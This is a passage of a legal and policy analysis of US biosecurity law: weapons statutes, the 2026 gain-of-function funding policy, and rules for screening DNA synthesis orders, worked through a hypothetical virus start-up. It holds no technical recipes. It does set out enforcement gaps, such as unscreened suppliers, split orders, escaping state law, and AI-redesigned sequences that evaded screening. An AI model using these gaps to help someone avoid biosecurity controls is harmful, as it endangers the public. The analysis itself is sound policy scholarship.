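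*Bond* does not protect people who plan serious attacks. In *United States v. Le* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York upheld a conviction under section 175 of a man who had tried to buy ricin online, and it rejected his argument based on *Bond*. A plan to release a contagious virus would resemble the local quarrel in *Bond* even less. *Bond* is more useful to a defendant whose purpose was peaceful, because a prosecutor would then be asking the court to use a weapons law to enforce laboratory safety.

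### The founder who intends to release the virus

In the harmful version of the test case, section 175(a) covers the founder as soon as he develops or acquires the agent in order to release it. He may be guilty of attempt even earlier, if he intends the crime and takes a substantial step toward it. Ordering the DNA to build the virus is a much stronger basis for an attempt charge than designing the virus on a computer, which might count only as preparation.

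Courts have accepted ordinary materials as evidence of this crime when the purpose was clear. In 2014, a jury convicted two north Georgia men over a plot to kill federal agents and judges, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One of them, Samuel Crump, appealed, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that section 175 gives fair warning to a person who possesses castor beans, knows how to extract ricin and intends to kill with it. Anyone may own castor beans, so the crime depended on intent. A DNA order from the start-up would look just as ordinary without evidence of the founder's plan.

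Prosecutors would have to get that evidence from messages, chat logs or a colleague. The founder can use his business plan to give a peaceful explanation for the trained staff and laboratory equipment. If his employees do not know what he intends, there is no co-conspirator who might testify. Section 175(a) allows a life sentence, but it may be of little use until someone finds a document or witness that contradicts the business plan.

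The government needs less proof to stop the project than to convict someone. Section 176 lets the Attorney General seek a warrant to seize an agent connected with a section 175 offense. In an emergency, officials can seize and destroy the agent without a warrant if they have probable cause. To keep seized property, the government must show a court that its case is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

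Section 177 also allows a civil injunction, without proof of a plan to attack, against developing an agent that has "no apparent justification" for a peaceful purpose. But the founder's cover story again protects him, because a plausible medical project is an apparent justification. A government lawyer would do better to seek an injunction against the section 175 offense itself, using whatever evidence of intent the FBI has found.

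### The founders who ignore the warning

Most of the criminal law does not cover the reckless version. The founders want to develop a medical product, so section 175(a) does not apply. They have not used a weapon or taught anyone to make one. Their virus is not a select agent, so they do not have to register, pass an FBI check or undergo inspection.

The closest federal charge is under section 175(b), which requires that a peaceful purpose "reasonably" justify the type and quantity of the agent under the circumstances. A sincere peaceful motive may not be enough, so a prosecutor could argue that a medical project does not reasonably justify keeping a more transmissible virus when the company has a written warning and has refused an outside safety review.

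The argument is respectable but would be a weak basis for a prosecution. The subsection expressly protects genuine research, and the founders would call scientists to defend theirs. Congress also declared in 1990 that it did not intend the original act to restrict peaceful science. That declaration does not strictly govern section 175(b), which Congress added in a later law, but a judge could still use it as a guide. The defense could also cite *Bond* to argue for a narrow reading.

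The word "knowingly" could also make the case harder to prove, because the Supreme Court often reads it to cover the facts that separate a crime from innocent conduct. If a court read it that way here, prosecutors would have to prove that the founders knew their virus lacked a reasonable justification. The scientist's warning shows that they knew about a danger, but that may not be enough to prove they knew this.

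An injunction is more promising, though still uncertain. The government must first show that the project has no apparent peaceful justification, which is difficult if the start-up has a real product plan. If the government succeeds, the start-up can defend itself under section 177 by showing both that its purpose is peaceful and that the type and quantity of the agent are reasonable for that purpose. The warning could matter a good deal to the second point.

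State law fills part of the gap. Many states punish reckless endangerment, which means consciously exposing others to a serious risk of death or injury, and can charge manslaughter if recklessness kills someone. Prosecutors could use the written warning as evidence in either case. But endangerment is often a misdemeanor, and a local prosecutor may learn of the project only after people fall ill. Proving that the company's virus caused a particular death would also require scientific evidence that few local offices can gather.

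### Companies that did not know

An AI developer that answered the start-up's questions, or a supplier that sold it DNA, has committed none of these federal weapons crimes if it did not know about a harmful plan, even if it was careless. Section 175(a) punishes a person who *knowingly* assists an organization. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and aiding and abetting requires an intention to help the crime succeed.

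A company cannot always avoid criminal liability by refusing to investigate. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge when someone believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. If a supplier's manager suspects a customer plans an attack and tells the staff not to ask questions, a prosecutor may have a case. Merely failing to set up good screening does not meet that test.

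Automated monitoring makes knowledge harder to prove. Suppose the developer's software flags the founder's chats but no employee reads the alert. Companies are generally responsible for what their employees know, but an unread alert probably doesn't count as knowledge of a particular user's intention. This discourages careful review, because a company that reviews its alerts carefully is more likely to acquire knowledge that a prosecutor can use against it. A victim might still sue for negligence under state law, where the test is what a reasonable company would have done.

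The standard is stricter for select agents. A supplier commits a crime under section 175b(b) if it transfers one to an unregistered customer and had "reasonable cause to believe" that the customer was not registered. If a synthetic genome can produce a listed virus, the supplier has to consider whether the customer is registered before it ships. The test-case supplier has no such duty because the virus is unlisted. If it sold the founder DNA in good faith, the criminal law gave it no reason to refuse.

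### Whether to widen the law

Congress could regulate the reckless start-up by listing agents according to their effects, starting with the seven outcomes in the July 2026 research policy. A company would then have to register before building a virus with one of those properties, regardless of who funded the work.

HHS might try to do this without Congress, but a new statute would be much safer. HHS's 2021 entry for SARS hybrids already describes a class of laboratory-made viruses. But 42 U.S.C. 262a directs HHS to list "each biological agent" that may pose a severe threat, and a challenger would argue that this wording requires it to name agents rather than describe their effects. Courts have also owed agencies less deference on such questions since the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024.

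The scientific objection is that people may not know what an altered virus does until they have made it. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that, for the foreseeable future, regulators would not be able to define select agents by predicting function from sequence. Biological AI models have improved such predictions since then, but probably not enough to justify a prison sentence based on a prediction alone. The policy's "non-trivial likelihood" test is workable when a reviewer can discuss a grant proposal with the scientist, but if it were an element of a felony, honest laboratories would be unsure which experiments were illegal.

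Congress could also create a federal recklessness offense to punish someone who makes or keeps an agent while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will cause an outbreak. The Clean Air Act has a similar offense for people who knowingly release hazardous pollutants and know that they are putting others in imminent danger, and a lesser offense for negligence. A recklessness offense would fit the reckless founders well, because they received a specific warning and went ahead.

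Scientists have good reason to worry about both proposals. A more vaguely defined crime would give investigators more room for mistakes like the one they made with Steven Kurtz, a Buffalo art professor who used harmless bacteria in his exhibits. The FBI investigated him as a possible bioterrorist in 2004. Prosecutors charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

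The measured effects of the select agent rules are mixed. Dias and colleagues, in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 rules. Research on both grew and more scientists entered the field, which is evidence that the rules did not broadly deter research. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. Some of that rise may reflect the government's rapid increase in biodefense spending after 2001. Still, a much broader list could impose similar costs on laboratories that study ordinary diseases.

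A recklessness offense could also discourage the warnings it depends on. If an email about a possible danger can become the main evidence at trial, a company may tell its scientists to raise concerns only in conversation. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting anyone who promptly seeks an outside safety review and follows its conditions. The founders could then have avoided prosecution by acting on their scientist's warning, and a laboratory that made an honest mistake after a proper review would have a defense.

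The case for a narrow recklessness offense is stronger than the case for attaching criminal penalties to every function-based judgment. Function-based rules are more useful as a civil duty to notify an agency, which would answer quickly, with criminal penalties only for people who ignore the answer. That arrangement would give the reckless start-up clear notice before it built the virus. It would be less effective against a founder who lies to the agency, but the lie would itself be a federal crime, and prosecutors could prove it without showing that he planned an attack.

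## Overseeing research through federal funding conditions

Conditions attached to federal funding already require scientists who receive it to tell the government about dangerous experiments, even when the agent is not on any list.

### From the 2014 policy to the 2026 ban

In 2014 the White House told research institutions to review "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate work that someone could readily misuse. That policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Guidance in 2017 added a separate pre-funding review for work expected to create more dangerous versions of pathogens with pandemic potential. A 2024 policy combined the two and covered many more agents and nine kinds of experiment. Institutions were to start applying it on May 6, 2025.

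President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. He argued in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the previous administration had allowed DGOF research with too little oversight. The order ended federal funding for such research in countries with inadequate oversight and in "countries of concern", which include China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended funding for other DGOF research until a new policy was ready.

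NIH moved much faster than the White House. From May 7 it refused new applications for DGOF research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18 it told institutions to search their portfolios and report by June 30 (Elliott 2025). The suspension covered even unfunded collaborations, according to NIH's notice as quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. The White House took more than fourteen months to issue the July 2026 research policy, although the order allowed 120 days for a new policy.

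*Two Terribles* came out during that wait, so Baker describes the 2024 policy, which no longer applies. A lawyer who relied on the article for current law would look for the wrong categories of experiment. Baker asks whether the 2024 policy covered the full range of risks from synthetic biology, and that question is still worth asking about the new policy.

### What the policy prohibits

The U.S. Government sorts risky research into four categories.

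| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research, which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research, which could potentially result in one of those outcomes | Allowed only after an outside body reviews it to make sure that it is not DGOF research |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
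| Other foreign research that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The seven outcomes are:

- making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it
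- making the agent resist useful treatments or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that produces one of these outcomes counts only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or heavy trade losses in an important farm commodity. A study of how a common bacterium becomes resistant to one of several antibiotics would produce a listed outcome but probably could not do that much damage.

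The ban on work with entities of concern covers all federally funded life sciences research, with no such threshold. Even a harmless study of soil microbes would lose its federal funding if the work took place in a country of concern.

### How a proposal moves through review

Before applying for an NIH grant, a university virologist must decide whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to her answer in writing. Her university must attest that her answer is correct, and an official it designates certifies the application.

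If her answer is no, the project continues much like any other, although NIH must still look for risks she missed. The independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government, may also randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the panel could audit none.

If the project may be potential DGOF research, the researcher takes it to her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five qualified scientists without conflicts of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If NIH is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that none becomes DGOF research. NIH sends these documents to the review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared health or agricultural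 emergency, or where the work is critical to national security, officials can request a review of 30 days or less.

This body is less separate than the term "independent third-party" suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it with subject-matter experts, and the agency that wants to fund the project makes the final decision. But the body gives national security lawyers a place in the process. Its members must include experts in law enforcement and national security, and the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the State Department must have a chance to share what they know about a proposal.

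After the award, the university committee checks the risk plan at least once a year. If the virologist finds that her work may have become DGOF research, she must stop at once and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours. She can lose her funding for failing to recognize an unexpected result as well as for failing to report one. This rule is harsh because researchers in her field often run experiments to find out what will happen.

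### Deadlines that have passed

The review body was due by October 18, 2026. The list of entities of concern and the guidance for institutions were due by November 17. Agencies have until January 16, 2027, to issue their own implementation rules and change their award terms, and institutions must set up their committees by then. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

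By early December the government did not appear to have published the list or NIH's guidance, or announced the review body's members. Some of this work may be finished but not public, since officials have to publish the list only "as appropriate". This list is separate from the BIOSECURE Act's list of "biotechnology companies of concern", which is due by December 18, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

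NIH is keeping projects identified as potential DGOF research on hold until it has its own requirements in place, and some have been on hold since the summer of 2025. A university lawyer therefore has to apply the 2025 suspension to current projects while preparing for a review system whose details are unsettled.

### The dispute over the definitions

The U.S. Government argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard" and will restore public trust in research. NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya argued more fundamentally, in a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Nextgov, that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all. The policy also allows for essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons.

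The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight but objects to this version of it. ASM (2026) calls the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous and argues that broad definitions and high penalties will shut down work the country needs for future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some people who favor tighter regulation also fear the vague wording could cause confusion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomes parts of the executive order but warns that it threatens research needed for pandemic preparedness.

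Supporters see the same breadth as an advantage. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson praises case-by-case review of uncertain projects because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

The policy's text supports the complaint about ambiguity. The policy uses "substantial risk" to separate prohibited research from research that can still get funding, but does not define the term. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's value for medical countermeasures against its possible harm, so the same experiment might count as DGOF research in one project and not in another. The definition of a risk mitigation plan is even more puzzling, because every potential DGOF project needs such a plan to get funding, yet the definition states that the plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research.

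Agencies could fix most of this by adding worked examples to their guidance. The objection to the ban itself is harder to answer because it depends on how much these experiments have helped scientists prepare for outbreaks, which virologists have debated for well over a decade.

### Agents designed on a computer

The exemption for computational work lets a federally funded team use a biological AI model to design a more transmissible virus, provided no entity of concern takes part. If the team then proposes to build the virus, the computer work may count against the proposal, because the team will struggle to argue that it does not seek a more transmissible virus after deliberately designing one.

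One good reason to exempt the design stage is that scientists use similar models to develop vaccines and drugs. The exemption also suits the administration, which wants more AI in science and launched its Genesis Mission for this purpose in November 2025, as Nextgov notes.

The policy is weak on what happens to the design afterward. Its definition of serious societal consequences includes "an information hazard", but DGOF research has to involve a biological agent, and a sequence file is not one. The team could finish its grant and publish a dangerous design without proposing laboratory work, and a private company could then build it. An agency can still refuse to fund such a project or attach its own conditions, because the policy permits computational research without requiring anyone to fund it. The policy gives the interagency group that monitors AI and biology no deadline and no power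 to stop a project.

### How the conditions are enforced

As under the 2026 screening policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility. A violation by one grant recipient can also count as a violation by the employer, so a university has a strong reason to know what each of its laboratories is doing. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Butler Snow advises institutions to start preparing before the guidance arrives and notes that they must evaluate all their life sciences research, including projects nobody considers risky.

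Under the False Claims Act, a person who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If the start-up in the test case had a federal grant for its virus project, the scientist who wrote the warning could sue over a false attestation.

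A false statement violates the Act only if it is material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The new award terms will require recipients to confirm that compliance with the policy is material. This confirmation helps the government but does not guarantee a win, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label does not by itself establish materiality.

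The ambiguous definitions matter less for liability under the Act than they might seem to. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Court held that "knowingly" depends on what the defendant actually believed. A virologist who honestly misjudges "substantial risk" should therefore not be liable, though she could still lose her funding because the policy's own penalties don't depend on what she knew. But if she believes that the policy covers her project and attests that it does not, she can be liable even if her lawyer later finds a reasonable reading that would have excluded it.

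### Constitutional limits on the conditions

The government can impose conditions on grant recipients that it could not impose on everyone, but the Constitution limits those conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal grants to states must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending. A state university that lost its funding over the meaning of "substantial risk" could argue that it never had fair notice, though clear agency guidance would weaken that argument considerably. The policy easily meets the related-purpose requirement because it attaches laboratory safety conditions to funding for laboratory research.

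Agencies are on firmer legal ground when a funding condition bans an experiment than when it stops scientists from publishing the results. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made federally funded groups fighting AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded program. A federal trial court had already gone further in 1991, when it sided with Stanford University and held unconstitutional a contract clause that restricted publication of preliminary results from federally funded research on an artificial heart.

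The executive branch also needs congressional authority for the conditions it imposes. The policy cites section 2315 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which required the White House science office to update its rules on dangerous pathogen research. The section also bars the health department from funding foreign entities' work on certain dangerous pathogens in countries of concern. The policy's ban covers every agency and all life sciences research, so a challenger could argue that the White House went beyond what Congress approved. The government would reply that agencies have broad discretion over whom they fund.

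A laboratory may not survive even if it wins such a case. NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered some of the cuts reversed, according to *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. In August 2025 the Supreme Court indicated in an interim order that claims over terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant, and a research team may have broken up long before the money arrives.

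### Which committees review biological risk

Baker wants lawyers and policymakers to index the requirements of institutional review boards, the committees he describes as the main check on academic research. He would then ask whether the boards address the risks of synthetic biology and whether officials need other tools to learn what laboratories are doing. He would also ask what other countries do, whether industry needs similar review, and whether anyone can verify and enforce the rules.

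The questions are good, but institutional review boards are the wrong place for the index to start because they mainly protect research participants. In the test case, the reckless founders might not deal with a board until they wanted to try their medical product on patients, long after they had built the virus.

Institutional biosafety committees are much closer to the problem because they review laboratory work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids under the NIH Guidelines, which are a condition of NIH funding. Institutions must register their committees with NIH. They must report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately if someone is exposed in a higher-containment laboratory, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Since June 2025, they have also had to post the committees' meeting minutes online. An index of biosafety oversight could start from these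 records.

These committees mostly ask how to do an experiment safely, while the new institutional review entities have to ask whether it should be done. A useful index would cover both groups and identify universities that give both jobs to the same few people.

NIH proposed a broader biosafety policy in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes an expansion from recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids to all biohazards, including naturally occurring human pathogens and toxins. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), a senior official would have to give a written assurance of compliance every four years. Institutions would have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites but would no longer send one to NIH each year. Compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding, so even the final policy would not resolve Baker's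 question about industry.

Other laws extend review to private companies. The Food and Drug Administration requires an institutional review board to review most clinical drug trials, whoever pays for them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated recombinant DNA work in private as well as university laboratories since the late 1970s, and its large biotechnology industry grew under those rules.

### Research without federal money

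The July 2026 research policy reaches some privately funded work. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research paid for by others and report it every year to its main funding agency. The university does not have to stop that research; the policy only "strongly" encourages it to make plans for doing so.

The start-up in the test case has no such duty. Its work on the virus could well meet the definition of DGOF research, and the scientist's written warning would be good evidence of the risk, but the founders don't have to attest to anything, set up a committee or tell an agency. The policy encourages unfunded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight, and failure to do so may affect their eligibility for later grants and contracts. That might influence the reckless founders if they hoped to sell their product to the government, but it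 wouldn't deter a founder who plans to release the virus.

If the company accepted even a small federal life sciences grant, it would have to evaluate all its research and report the virus project each year, although it could lawfully continue the project with private money.

Executive Order 14292 called for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" certain research done without federal funds, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The order set a deadline of 180 days. In July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order, the policy's first footnote still described privately funded research as something a working group "will" explore. The footnote also acknowledges the need for further statutory action.

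The bills before Congress would not close this gap. H.R. 4729, introduced on July 23, 2025, would codify the executive order. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025) predicts that the bill will increase compliance requirements even at private research facilities. That seems doubtful, because the order's immediate restrictions apply to federal funding. Codifying the order would mainly prevent a later President from revoking the restrictions unilaterally. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board that could block high-risk projects, but only federally funded ones.

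The two federal bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Florida has gone further than Congress, and since 2023 has prohibited research reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. If the start-up were in Florida, the state might be able to stop the project before anyone fell ill, provided officials learned of it and could show the virus met the definition. The founders could avoid that law by moving to another state.

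## Controlling the sale of synthetic DNA

The start-up in the test case can stay out of Florida, turn down federal grants and avoid every listed pathogen, but it still needs DNA to turn its design into a virus. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that AI may produce dangerous designs, but that these "still need to pass through the physical world", and that suppliers are one of the few places where a government can stop them. Many current proposals rest on this argument.

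Checking DNA orders at the point of sale interferes less with ordinary science than most alternatives. A supplier already has the customer's name, address and order, and can fill most orders without asking for anything more. Nobody can withdraw a sequence once it is public, and limits on biological AI models would affect vaccine designers as well as attackers.

Suppliers don't control every way to obtain a DNA sequence, though. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Even with the DNA it ordered, the start-up would still have to build a virus in its laboratory.

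### How a supplier checks an order

Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, describes how screening works in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

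Deciding which matches a person should review is difficult because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. In 2010 the health department (HHS) recommended a "Best Match" rule, under which a supplier would follow up on an order if its closest match in the database was a regulated agent. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had a person read the whole list of matches instead, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. HHS acknowledged that scientists had criticized its rule but thought clear criteria for sending an order to a human reviewer would be hard to write.

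Both methods look for a resemblance to something known. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned sequences had exposed weaknesses in widely used screening software. By then, several developers had already repaired their programs. The repaired programs flagged about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the team judged most likely to remain harmful, based on computer predictions rather than laboratory tests. The episode is a good reason to require suppliers to keep their software current.

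### From voluntary checks to the 2024 framework

Until 2024 the federal government offered suppliers only advice about screening. HHS (2023) recommended that they look for sequences designed to evade lists of regulated organisms. According to ASPR, the department also asked makers of benchtop synthesizers to check sequences before the machines printed them. Companies could ignore this advice, and Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system".

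The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) added a financial incentive on April 29, 2024, when it announced its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). As a condition of federal life sciences funding, scientists were to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

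Suppliers were to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). Companies vouched for their own compliance. A maker of benchtop machines, for example, could post a statement online or give one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the center's *Manufacturers* (2024).

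In October 2026, the framework was due to start judging sequences by function and to extend checks to stretches as short as 50 nucleotides. But President Trump had already ordered OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the replacement took eighteen months. Suppliers had to decide whether to spend money preparing for the October deadline when the framework might not last. Even specialists described its status differently. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had scrapped the framework in 2025, while Ram treated the October deadline as still in force.

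### How the 2026 screening policy works

The 2026 screening policy keeps the link to federal money but no longer relies on each company's word. NTI describes a system with four participants:

- Buyers who receive federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must get synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- Suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a verified screener, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
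- Screeners, which compare orders with sequences of concern, must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- NIST verifies the screeners, writes the standards and tests both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The screener's direct report to the FBI is an improvement. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier that wanted a sale could persuade itself that an order was fine, and the FBI would never hear of it. Now the supplier reports the concerns it can't resolve, and the screener, which has less interest in the sale, also tells the FBI about the flag.

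The eight-year record requirement should help prosecutors. Federal law generally allows eight years to charge terrorism offenses that don't carry the death penalty, including violations of section 175, and sets no limit if the offense created a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. An investigator who traces an outbreak to a laboratory several years later should still be able to find out what the laboratory bought.

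The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers. The new policy requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Gronvall notes that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for the many machines already in laboratories.

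The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days, according to Wang, which would put it fully in force by about October 11, 2027. Whether NIST can keep to that schedule depends partly on money, since its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that NIST has much to do in little time without assured funds.

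The House has passed H.R. 3029, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record, would authorize $5 million a year for NIST's work from fiscal 2027 through 2031. The Senate received it on July 21, 2026, and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

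None of this applies to the start-up in the test case. Its supplier has no federally funded customers to lose, so the supplier has little reason to seek certification. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this.

Some suppliers that serve both kinds of customer will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient. Whether the start-up's order is screened therefore depends on which supplier the founders choose. A founder who plans an attack would look for one that doesn't screen orders. The reckless founders might choose the same supplier just because it was cheaper.

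### An illustration of the review workload

Screening costs money mainly because people have to review the orders that software flags. The figures below are invented to show how these costs work and do not describe a real supplier. In this example, the software flags 3% of orders. A first review takes 20 minutes, and one flagged order in ten needs four more hours of questions to the customer. A reviewer costs $75 an hour, and each supplier also pays $100,000 a year for software, audits and record storage.

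| | Large supplier | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged orders | 3,000 | 150 |
| Hours on first looks | 1,000 | 50 |
| Hours on customer questions | 1,200 | 60 |
| Review cost per order | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Software, audit and storage cost per order | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| Total cost per order | $2.65 | $21.65 |

The large supplier needs a little more than one full-time reviewer, which is a manageable expense. If a broader, function-based definition doubled the flag rate to 6%, the review cost would double to $3.30 an order. The fixed cost is the problem for the small supplier, because it has far fewer orders to spread it over.

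The reviewer's job is also difficult. If one of the large supplier's 100,000 orders came from an attacker and the software flagged it, 2,999 of the 3,000 flagged orders would be harmless. A reviewer who has cleared hundreds of harmless orders in a row may well clear the dangerous one too, so NIST's test orders are as important for checking the staff as for checking the software.

### The Senate bill and the California law

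Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on January 29, 2026. It would legally require suppliers to screen, whether or not their customers take federal money. California has already enacted a narrower law, AB 1864, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final text.

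| | S. 3741 | AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States, or who makes and sells, or resells, synthesis equipment to them | Suppliers and equipment makers that produce in California or sell or deliver to customers there |
| Who writes the rules | The Commerce Department, within one year of enactment, with a review at least every two years | The legislature, which adopted the 2024 federal framework as revised that September |
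| Audits | Audits, plus test orders at random intervals | None; companies post a statement of compliance online |
| Penalties | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company; court orders to stop a violation | Up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues |
| Who enforces it | The US Attorney General, through civil suits | The state attorney general, through civil suits |
| Effect on other rules | Replaces earlier federal guidance that was voluntary; no clause on state law | Later federal changes have no effect unless the legislature adopts them |
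| Status in early December 2026 | In the Senate Commerce Committee | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The Senate bill would cover the supplier in the test case. It would also require a shared system for detecting split orders, in which a buyer divides a sequence among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. The Commerce Department could add new sequences of concern to its list provisionally, without waiting for a full review.

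Still, S. 3741 needs work. It does not expressly require suppliers to keep order records or report suspicious customers to the FBI, as the 2026 screening policy does. Its definition of a supplier covers companies that resell equipment but, read literally, not companies that resell DNA they did not make. It also excludes US companies that sell only to foreign customers. NTI wants a final law to cover resellers and foreign sales.

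The bill also has a mistaken cross-reference. It would let the Attorney General sue a supplier that fails to correct problems within a grace period "set forth by subsection (a)(5)(C)", but the grace period is in subsection (a)(5)(B), and there is no paragraph (C). A ricin charge failed in *Gibbs* because of a wrong section number, so Congress should fix this error before a defendant can exploit it.

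The bill sets the maximum penalty for a company at $750,000 but does not specify whether that applies to each violation or to all of them together. If it covers all of them, California's penalty of $5,000 a day could cost a company more, even though it looks smaller, because it would total $1.825 million over a year.

S. 3741 also doesn't make clear what would happen to the 2026 screening policy. The bill replaces only voluntary guidance, and the government could reasonably argue that a funding condition with penalties isn't voluntary. If that argument held, suppliers would face both the Commerce rules and the funding policy. Congress could avoid duplication by directing Commerce to accept NIST's certifications under the existing policy.

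H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, covers the same subject. Its official purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which indicates that its sponsors rely on Congress's power over trade rather than its power over grants. They introduced it on August 31, 2026, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, probably this one, as narrower than the Senate bill. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them.

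### California's frozen standard

The California Assembly gave AB 1864 its final approval by 77 votes to none, and CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) lists a floor discussion of 47 seconds. The law turns federal advice into state law by requiring companies doing business in California to comply wherever the federal framework uses the word "should".

California created a problem by adopting one version of the framework and ruling out automatic updates. *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) shows that the bill already relied on the September 2024 version when the committee heard it on June 23, more than a year after the President ordered the framework replaced. The White House issued the replacement 36 days after Newsom signed the bill.

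Freezing the text protects California from a later administration that might weaken the federal standard, but it also leaves the state with requirements that the federal government will not maintain. The framework's stricter provisions, including the function-based definition, do not bind companies in California until October 13, 2027. The federal government never issued the guidance that Ram thought companies needed to apply those provisions.

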